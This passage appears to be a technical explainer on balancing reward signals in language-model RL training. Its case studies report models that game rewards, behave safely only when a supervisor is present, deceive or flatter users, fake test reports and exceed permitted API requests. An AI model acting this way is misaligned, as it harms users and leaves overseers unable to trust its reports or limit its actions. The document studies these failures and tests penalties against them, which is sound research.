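Answers with above-average scores become more likely in proportion to their lead. To find the effect on one objective, multiply by that objective's own reward r(y) and add up over all answers. The average of r then changes by about

η × [average of (r × s) − (average of r) × (average of s)]

The bracket is the *covariance* of r and s, which is positive when answers with a high r also tend to have a high s. When η is small enough to ignore η², an objective therefore improves only if its reward covaries positively with the combined score over the model's current answers. If the covariance is negative, the objective declines even as the combined score rises. The covariance can change sign as the model's answers change during training, so an objective can improve at first and then decline under the same weights. Lu and Jiang show that the law still holds for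 the clipped updates used in GRPO if clipping doesn't remove too much of the update.

For a safety example, let a compliant rollout score 1 for safety and a violation 0. A share p of rollouts violate the rule, and these earn 0.6 points more task reward on average. If safety has weight w_s and the task has weight w_t, the covariance between compliance and the combined score is

p(1 − p) × (w_s − 0.6w_t)

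The second factor is the condition for a sufficient penalty again, and it sets the direction of learning. The frequency of violations affects only the speed. With both weights at 1 and a step size of 0.1, one update has these effects:

| Share of violations (p) | p(1 − p) | Covariance | Compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 50% to 51% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.004 | 99% to 99.04% |
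| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 0% |

Compliance rises 25 times faster when half of the rollouts violate the rule than when one in a hundred does. Doubling the safety weight would make learning only 3.5 times faster. If every rollout violates the rule, no weight has any effect.

Slow progress against rare violations isn't necessarily a problem. In this idealised update, the odds of a violation shrink by the same proportion at every step, so reducing violations from 50% to 1% takes about 115 steps, and reducing them from 1% to 0.1% takes about 58. Slow change in the wrong direction is more dangerous, because a developer may not notice it.

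Suppose the developer adds a third reward, also with weight 1, for short answers. Skipping a safety check saves words, so 70% of violating rollouts earn this reward and only 20% of compliant ones do. The second factor becomes 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1. The task and brevity rewards together outweigh the safety reward, though neither would by itself. If violations start at 1%, they reach 50% after 460 steps and 92% after 700, but a developer who tested the model after 100 steps would find violations in only 2.7% of rollouts.

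Lu and Jiang's own method addresses this by raising an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. It gave the best balance of the three objectives, although its accuracy was slightly below the Lagrangian method's on the two Qwen2.5 models. With a safety reward, however, the covariance approaches zero at any weight as violations become rare. Because the method never lowers a weight, it would keep increasing the weight on a rule that the model already follows almost every time.

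### What normalisation does to the weights

GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled Han's safety weight. It can also hide differences between rollouts when a model is trained on several rewards at once, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*.

Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the totals. GDPO, the alternative that the researchers developed at Nvidia, normalises each reward separately before adding them. (It then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

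| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under GRPO, a rollout that meets both objectives gets no more credit than one that meets only one. GDPO distinguishes the two cases.

The last row matters most for safety, because it includes the case where one rollout complies but fails at the task while the other violates and succeeds. With equal weights, such a pair gives neither method a training signal. If the two rewards always add up to 1, their normalised values are equal and opposite, so they cancel in a group of any size unless the weights differ. This includes a group of three rollouts where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO does better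 in that case.

Combining GDPO with the covariance law gives a simple rule for those weights. Within a group that contains both compliant and violating rollouts, the direction of learning for compliance depends on the sign of

w_s + w_t × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between compliance and task reward in that group. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so a safety weight larger than the task weight is always enough, whether a violation earns 0.6 extra points or 600. The developer no longer has to know the gain. But for the same reason, a trivial gain can count as much as a huge one. With a safety weight of 1, a task weight of 1.2 and a gain of 0.6, the plain sum favours compliance by 0.28 points, while separate normalisation can favour the violation.

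Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with equal weights on correct answers and on staying within a length limit. Correctness dropped early on under both methods, although by the rule it should at worst have stayed level under GDPO. The length reward reached almost its maximum within about 100 steps. A likely reason is that when every answer to a hard problem is wrong, the correctness reward provides no signal for that group but the length reward still does, and the resulting update changes parameters that the model uses for all problems. Correctness later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

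GDPO also did better on most of the other tests. In training a small model to use software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%, averaged over five runs. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates totals of 1 and 2, but in the same test the model never learned the required format. In a coding experiment with GRPO, adding a reward for programs that run without errors cut the error rate on one benchmark from 14.1% to 3.9%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 14.2% to 19.3%, even though the length reward was unchanged. Under GDPO, that share rose less, from 14.3% to 15.8%.

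Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found the same need for separate normalisation in models that learn without an answer key. They rewarded a model for agreement among its sampled answers, scored from 0 to 1, and for confidence in its own words, scored on a different scale. When they combined the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten, leaving the agreement reward with almost no effect. Normalising each reward separately fixed the imbalance, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 steps unless they also penalised it for becoming too certain.

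### Changing a weight and adding a gate

Developers who want one reward to matter less usually lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a maths problem and up to 1 point for using no more than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length.

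When the length reward had a weight of 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since a model can easily learn to write less and will do so even for a small reward.

Another explanation is that normalisation magnifies rare failures, because it divides by a small standard deviation. Suppose that eight answers in a group of 16 are correct, and that one of those eight is the only overlong answer in the group. Under GDPO, that answer gets +0.97 for being correct and −3.75 for being too long. With a length weight of 0.5, its net advantage is −0.91, so training still discourages it. With a weight of 0.25, its net advantage is +0.03. If the rare failure were a safety violation, the same magnification would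 help the alignment signal.

A more dependable approach was to pay the length reward only when the answer was also correct. The results on AIME were:

| Training | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this gate, correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training, and lowering the length weight had a steady effect on the number of overlong answers. Under GDPO, the model ended up more accurate than before training and exceeded the length limit far less often.

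The covariance law explains why a gate helps. If short answers tend to be wrong, an ungated length reward can work against correctness. A gate gives the length reward only to correct answers, so the covariance between the two rewards can't be negative.

A developer could use the same design for safety by giving the task reward only to rollouts that comply. A violation then earns nothing, however much it achieves, so the developer doesn't need to calculate a penalty. The design has three weaknesses. First, an undetected violation still receives the full reward. Second, a model that almost never complies almost never receives the task reward, so it learns little about the task. Third, the gated reward must never be negative. In the tool-use experiment, for example, correctness scores ran from −3 to 3. If a violation replaced such a score with 0, a model that was likely to score below 0 could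 improve its score by breaking the rule.

### Making shortfalls count most

A gate is all-or-nothing, but a developer can also reduce the value of doing very well on one objective. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this for reward models trained on human preferences. They first choose a reference answer that is good enough. For harmlessness, it can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They then replace an answer's score r with

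log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ converts the difference into the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer. Far below the reference, each extra point of r adds nearly a full point to the transformed reward. Far above it, an extra point adds almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues compare two answers. One has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The other has a 99% chance on one property and 45% on the other. Each answer's raw scores add up to 4.39, so a plain sum treats the answers as equal. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other. Training then raises the balanced answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 1.8, if the penalty for moving away from the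 starting model has weight 1.

They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success when it beat the starting model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum succeeded more often than the best of nine weighted sums, whether the model had moved a little or a long way from its starting point. When they trained for one property at a time, the transformation also reduced shortcuts, such as answering harmful requests by telling the user to see a doctor or a lawyer. Both parts of the formula were necessary, since subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing and applying the logarithm alone made the results worse.

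The transformation limits how much a competing reward can offset a safety shortfall. Once an answer is as helpful as the reference, further gains in helpfulness can offset at most a halving of its chance of being harmless enough. The limit is much weaker when the model is bad at its task. An answer with a 1% chance of being helpful enough and a 99% chance of being harmless enough scores about 0.01. One with a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 2% chance of being harmless enough scores 0.018, so training pushes the model toward the second answer.

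The method also assumes that, for a given answer, judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. But annotators' errors may be correlated, since a confident tone could make an answer seem both more helpful and safer than it is.

### When the model never tries the safe behaviour

None of these methods helps when the safe behaviour never appears in a rollout, as when all four of the delivery robot's rollouts went through the yard and none took the road.

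Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for this problem in a text version of the *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO with four rollouts per group. Training used only the score visible to the agent, a small penalty for invalid moves, and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

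In two of the four games, the visible score differs from a hidden safety score, which the models never received:

- In *Absent Supervisor*, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The visible score deducts points for this only when a supervisor is present, while the safety score always does.
- In *Boat Race*, the visible score rewards the agent for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction, while the safety score measures progress around the track.

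In the other two, *Island Navigation* and *Distributional Shift*, the visible score is the same as the safety score, so the models trained on exactly what the designers wanted.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. This explanation is doubtful for the first two games, where the training reward was flawed. In *Absent Supervisor*, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, and a safety score of about 25. It is unlikely to have scored so high on the visible measure if it regularly crossed the tile under supervision. It had probably found the safe route and used it only when a supervisor was present, which is what the visible score rewarded.

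In *Boat Race*, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models moved back and forth over a single arrow, earning a visible score of about 22 and a safety score near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned a safety score of 48, but a visible score of only 24. Even if the trained models had tried a few laps, the reward would have done little to reinforce them.

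*Island Navigation* is better evidence for the explanation. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and the best possible score is about 45. Both reaching the goal and entering the water end the attempt, and the smaller models treated the water as the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step, so it scored better by entering the water immediately than by wandering without finding the goal, and GRPO therefore reinforced entering the water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters kept heading for the water. With 14 billion, one run reached a score of about 45, but the result was not stable across the three runs.

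The reward was correct in this game, and the safe policy would have earned far more than drowning. Raising the weight on the reward would have made no difference, because the rollouts would still have compared the same way. Such training can also succeed, as in *Distributional Shift*, where the agent has to avoid lava and models of all four sizes improved steadily.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts didn't change the outcome in *Absent Supervisor* or *Island Navigation*. In *Absent Supervisor*, a prompt that told the model to explore and to question the obvious move only delayed its return to the shortcut, and showing it ten past steps instead of two didn't help either. A small bonus for varying their words had no effect on the models, and one ten times larger made their output incoherent. Exploration in these games requires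 an agent to stick with a different route for many steps, and random variation in its wording rarely produces that.

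## Two reward failures in ChatGPT, flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5 models

OpenAI has described two cases where its rewards changed ChatGPT in ways it didn't intend. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, and from late 2025 a series of GPT-5 models mentioned goblins more and more often. Both happened in a product in daily use, which was trained with more reward signals than most experiments use. However, there is less public evidence about them than about most experiments, because OpenAI chose what to publish.

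### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, can harm people who ask a chatbot for personal advice, and OpenAI had noticed more users doing so than a year earlier.

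OpenAI trains such a model with several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also tried to make better use of newer data and of what ChatGPT remembers about a user.

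Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone, but the company's early view was that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

This can happen simply because rewards add up, just as the task and brevity rewards together outweighed a safety reward that neither outweighed alone. If a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 0.4 points from each of three changes, it comes out ahead only with all three, so a developer who tests the changes one at a time would miss the problem.

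A new signal can also weaken an old one whose weight stays the same. Suppose two uncorrelated signals each have a standard deviation of 1 within a group of answers. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. If training divides the total by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, a one-point difference on the old signal changes the advantage 29% less than before. OpenAI hasn't said whether its training works this way.

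### Why the release tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests and hands-on trials by expert staff. It also runs an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

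The A/B test results looked good, but the test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become a training reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on that measure whether or not its advice is good.

Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

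OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### Disagreement over the cause

OpenAI didn't publish the weights on its reward signals, explain how it combines them, or say what the primary signal measures. It also didn't report training the same model without the thumbs signal. Its diagnosis is therefore a judgement by people who could see the data, and outsiders can't check it.

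Several outsiders thought the problem went deeper than the balance between signals. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model rewarded for users' reactions will learn to manipulate users, and that no single balance set by hand can suit every situation. John Pressman, who writes about language models, complained that the post had too little detail to show whether OpenAI had made a simple release mistake or had a much more serious problem.

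The remedy depends on who is right. If the balance was wrong, OpenAI can lower the weight on user ratings until the primary signal outweighs them again. But that works only for flattery that the primary signal penalises. If the primary signal gives a flattering answer and an honest one the same score, any positive weight on the ratings favours flattery.

### Models trained to please simulated users

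*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested, in a controlled study, what happens when user approval is the reward. The study trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters. Models of that period were much weaker than today's, but the study isolates the effect of user approval, which OpenAI added to several other reward signals.

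Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. In each round, training treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
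| Booking a ticket | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Messages after a harmful choice that felt good at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The starting model mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

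In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore repeated that setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model had a short profile of each user, and it learned to encourage harmful habits in the gullible 2% while giving everyone else suitable advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see suitable advice about 98% of the time.

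Williams and colleagues then tried to restrain the model by mixing safety data, drawn from two public collections of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, into every round of training. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. This is probably because the added examples came from different conversations, and few or none covered the situation in which the two goals conflict. The model could learn to behave well in those conversations and still exploit gullible users, so a large share of safety data doesn't guarantee that safety gets a large weight when the goals conflict.

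Adding safety data also made the problem harder to find. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model. The safety data improved their scores but left most of the harm in place.

Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out training conversations in which it judged the model's behaviour harmful. This helped in some settings, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the reward for obvious lies but not for subtler steering.

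The study's main weakness is its simulated users. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, since its users enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the chatbot more highly. Their argument requires only that some people behave this way and that the model can recognise them.

### How much do people reward flattery?

Later work suggests that the effect of human ratings is smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how far each answer in three collections of human judgements agreed with the user, then compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones.

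In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 1.5 points in the Community Alignment dataset. Much of this preference was harmless, because an answer should agree with users when they are right.

But for mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points in the opposite direction in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably the better guide to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, since its voters are also users judging answers in an open chat. If so, OpenAI's suspicion of user feedback looks reasonable. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these judgements, so the gaps don't show how much training on them would increase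 sycophancy.

An AI judge used in place of users can also reward sycophancy. The same researchers asked a language model to write scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions still rewarded it. Those for supportiveness, for example, gave credit for validating the user's views.

They then used GRPO to train a model with 3 billion parameters under each set of instructions, and under an opposite set that played the quality down. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and with randomly chosen qualities the difference went in both directions.

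OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. A memory feature can therefore make a model more sycophantic without any change in reward.

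*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which training on a learned reward makes sycophancy worse. The condition is a version of the covariance law, applied to agreement with a user's false belief. The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops the increase, a penalty on agreement.

Suppose training would raise the share of answers that endorse a user's mistake from 30% to 50%. The odds of endorsement would rise from 0.43 to 1, a factor of 2.33. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight 1, subtracting 0.85 points (ln 2.33) from the reward of every such answer brings the share back to 30%. This correction requires a judge that can identify those answers, and it does not lower the share below the original 30%.

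### A personality that liked goblins

The goblin metaphors began with a reward for style. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained the model to follow such instructions by rewarding answers that suited the personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures.

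The first clear sign of the goblin problem came after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the overall level didn't seem alarming at the time.

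The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to users of the Nerdy personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with it as without it.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, but OpenAI didn't publish how much the words raised the scores. Even a small bonus can matter if it applies thousands of times and no other signal opposes it.

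### How the habit spread

A third of the goblin mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the personality, though they started from a much lower level without it.

OpenAI describes a loop that can make such a habit grow:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
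2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in later rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some rollouts as examples for the model to imitate.
5. Imitation makes the word more common still.

An answer that was rewarded for mentioning a goblin under the Nerdy prompt can be reused without that prompt, as an example of good writing in general. Small effects then compound. If 1% of answers mention goblins and each pass through the loop doubles the odds, the share after five passes is 24%. OpenAI searched the imitation data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

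The account prompted an experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained small models to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin, and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's message. In one comparison, goblins appeared in the following shares of answers:

| Training | With the persona prompt | With other prompts |
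|---|---|---|
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The model trained only under the persona prompt hardly showed the habit without that prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that the habit spread, because OpenAI compared relative increases, and a word can become many times more common and still be rare. The experiment also trained the model by imitation, whereas the spread OpenAI reported began in reinforcement learning.

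The last row more closely resembles the loop. After the model had learned about goblins without a system prompt, further training under the persona prompt raised goblin mentions elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. Reused examples may have done the same in OpenAI's models by making goblins part of their general style, which would have helped the effects of later Nerdy training spread more widely.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default character that influences a model's answers under every prompt. A habit trained under a prompt that evokes something close to this character should spread to all prompts, while a habit trained under an unusual persona should stay with that persona. Across 120 trained models and four habits, habits spread less when the training prompt was further from the default, as measured in the model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.72 for one type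 of model and 0.59 for the other, so distance is a useful but rough predictor of how far a habit will spread.

### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

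As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction leaves the learned habit in place and may not fully suppress it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model that had learned to accept harmful requests accepted all of them without a system prompt, and still accepted 26.2% when it was instructed to refuse.

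Filtering also has limits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored lists of invented syllables or numbers. The model in training never saw the judge's words, and the lists couldn't contain the animal's name. Its preference still moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 experiments that passed the researchers' checks. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the reward that differed between judges with different favourite animals.

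The shifts were tiny. In one set of runs, the relative probability of the two animals' names in a pair changed by 5% for otters and beavers and 18% for sloths and lemurs, and the animals the model chose hardly changed. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models. For a developer in OpenAI's position, deleting the telltale words may not be enough while the reward that favours them is still in use.

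### Why the two failures need different repairs

In GPT-4o, the signals gave conflicting rewards to the same answers. According to OpenAI, the primary signal had been restraining flattery, but competing signals in the new mix weakened its influence and flattery increased. Giving more weight to the primary signal, or less to user ratings, could reverse that.

Changing the balance of rewards would have helped less with the goblins than with the flattery. Outside the Nerdy personality, the style reward already had a weight of zero, and OpenAI mentions no signal that penalised irrelevant references to creatures there. A smaller reward would have slowed the habit's growth, but the model would have kept learning it from examples already in the training data.

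Nothing held the model's ordinary behaviour steady while it learned a special style. Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty that does this. It leaves the model free to change under the training prompt, but penalises changes from its original answers when there is no system prompt. They trained the goblin habit under a generic prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", from which it normally spreads widely. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%.

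They also tested the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where a model could get full marks by supplying its own fake test. The trained model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers without the penalty, depending on the prompt, and in at most 0.2% with it. The model trained with the penalty also kept most of its gain in real problem-solving. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped the cheating too, but eliminated most of that gain.

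Such a penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, so it would have come too late for a model like GPT-5.5 that had already learned the goblin habit from its imitation data. It could also block changes a developer wants to spread, such as the broader improvements OpenAI has reported from rewarding beneficial traits.

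## Agents rewarded for exceeding their permission, and a penalty that partly stopped them

Outsiders can't calculate what it would have taken to outweigh the rewards for flattery or goblins in ChatGPT. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a preprint of November 2026, Shen built tasks that make this calculation possible. Shen trained a small language model to do tasks with software tools, with and without a penalty for exceeding its permission.

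### Tasks where breaking a rule pays

The tasks contain a *verified conflict* between reward and rules. An agent can complete each task within the stated rules, but at least one violation earns more reward than any compliant strategy.

In the API tasks, the agent has a list of jobs to finish by a deadline. It can run a job locally or send requests to an outside service through its API, the interface programs use to call it. The instructions limit how many requests the agent may send. The environment counts every request, so the agent can't stay within the limit by switching accounts or collecting a billing credit.

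Each task has a restricted version and an expanded version, which differ only in what the agent is allowed to do. In one pair, a trained agent made 9 requests in the restricted version and scored 0.708 for useful work. In the expanded version, it made 17 requests and scored 1. Those 17 requests would also have scored 1 in the restricted version, because the score doesn't depend on what the agent is allowed to do.

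In the software-validation tasks, the agent repairs a faulty product, runs checks on it and publishes it with a report. The rules require a report on the current version, but an old report that shows a pass can raise the score even when the repairs are incomplete. The score can therefore rise while the real work gets worse. Shen also used allocation tasks, in which the agent spends a resource over several periods under a cumulative limit.

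To prove that a violation beats every compliant strategy, Shen calculates the best compliant score or an upper bound on it. For the API problem, one such bound is the best score in an easier version that keeps the deadline and the total allowance but ignores which jobs depend on others. No compliant strategy can exceed that score, so a violation that does beats them all. A loose bound can lead Shen to undercount these violations but not to overcount them.

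A *profitable violation* is an attempt that breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant strategy could. A *safe completion* is an attempt that finishes the task without breaking any rule.

Shen trained the 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Some runs used the task reward alone, while others subtracted 1 point from the final reward of any attempt that broke a rule. The instructions included the rules in both cases.

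### What the task reward taught

Shen varied how many of the training tasks contained a conflict. The rest gave the agent a larger allowance, which made the same profitable behaviour lawful. With task reward alone, the share of attempts with a profitable violation on restricted tasks was:

| Training tasks with a conflict | API tasks | Allocation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 18.8% | 25.0% |
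| All, with equal training | 81.3% | 37.5% |
| A quarter, after 128 updates | 97.9% | 83.3% |

The starting model committed profitable violations in six of 48 attempts at API tasks (12.5%). Early in training on the quarter mixture, the count had risen only to nine, but after 128 updates it was 47.

The mixture with conflicts in about half of its tasks and the mixture with conflicts in all of them both ended at 95.8% on API tasks, so fewer conflicts seem to have delayed the habit without preventing it. The covariance law predicts this when nothing in the ordinary tasks opposes the habit, and here nothing did, because making more requests was both allowed and rewarded in those tasks. The allocation results fit this pattern less well. The half mixture ended at 50%, well below the quarter mixture, but the runs had different lengths and Shen trained only one model on each mixture.

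On nine API tasks, training on task reward alone also increased the number of attempts in which the model broke rules, from 0 of 36 to 32 of 36.

### Why an accurate reward didn't prevent this

The reward in the API tasks accurately measured useful work. Extra requests completed more jobs, and with task reward alone, average work on restricted tasks rose from 0.675 to 0.908. The model's instructions stated the allowance, but the reward had no term for staying within it. When GRPO compared attempts at a restricted task, those that exceeded the allowance tended to get more done, so training made such attempts more likely.

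In this case the task reward didn't outweigh an alignment signal, because training had none. Measuring the work more accurately wouldn't have helped either.

The validation tasks had the more familiar problem of a misspecified score. Violations on these tasks rose from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48. Real repair work on the expanded versions fell from 0.926 to 0.208 because the model learned to raise the score with unsuitable reports. A developer could detect this by measuring the repairs independently.

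Testing only the model's ability would also have missed the API violations and shown only improvement. After 128 updates on the quarter mixture, the model scored a perfect 1 for real work on the expanded API tasks, where the extra requests were allowed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found, in four other test environments, that standard performance monitoring can miss such risks.

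### Adding a penalty from the start

Shen then trained the starting model with the 1-point penalty. The results on 24 pairs of API tasks, with two attempts at each version, were:

| | Starting model | Task reward alone | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Restricted: safe completions | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
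| Restricted: average work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Expanded: average work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Expanded: all work done | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

The environment records every violation, so by the threshold formula the penalty only has to exceed the gain from breaking a rule. In a software-release task that Shen worked out in detail, that gain was only 0.04, because the best compliant strategy earned 0.87 and a violation earned 0.91. A 1-point penalty is 25 times that gain, so compliance almost certainly scored best.

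After training, the penalised model still broke a rule in 4 of 48 attempts, although none of these violations earned more than a compliant strategy could. They may have been errors, such as losing count of requests, since about half of the starting model's violations brought no extra reward either.

The penalty reduced useful work less than the restricted results suggest. The model trained on task reward alone scored 0.908, but part of that work came from requests it had no permission to make. The expanded tasks give a fairer comparison because the extra requests were permitted. On those tasks, the penalty reduced average work from 0.999 to 0.965, and the model finished everything less often. This suggests the penalty made the model slightly overcautious, although it still did more work than before training.

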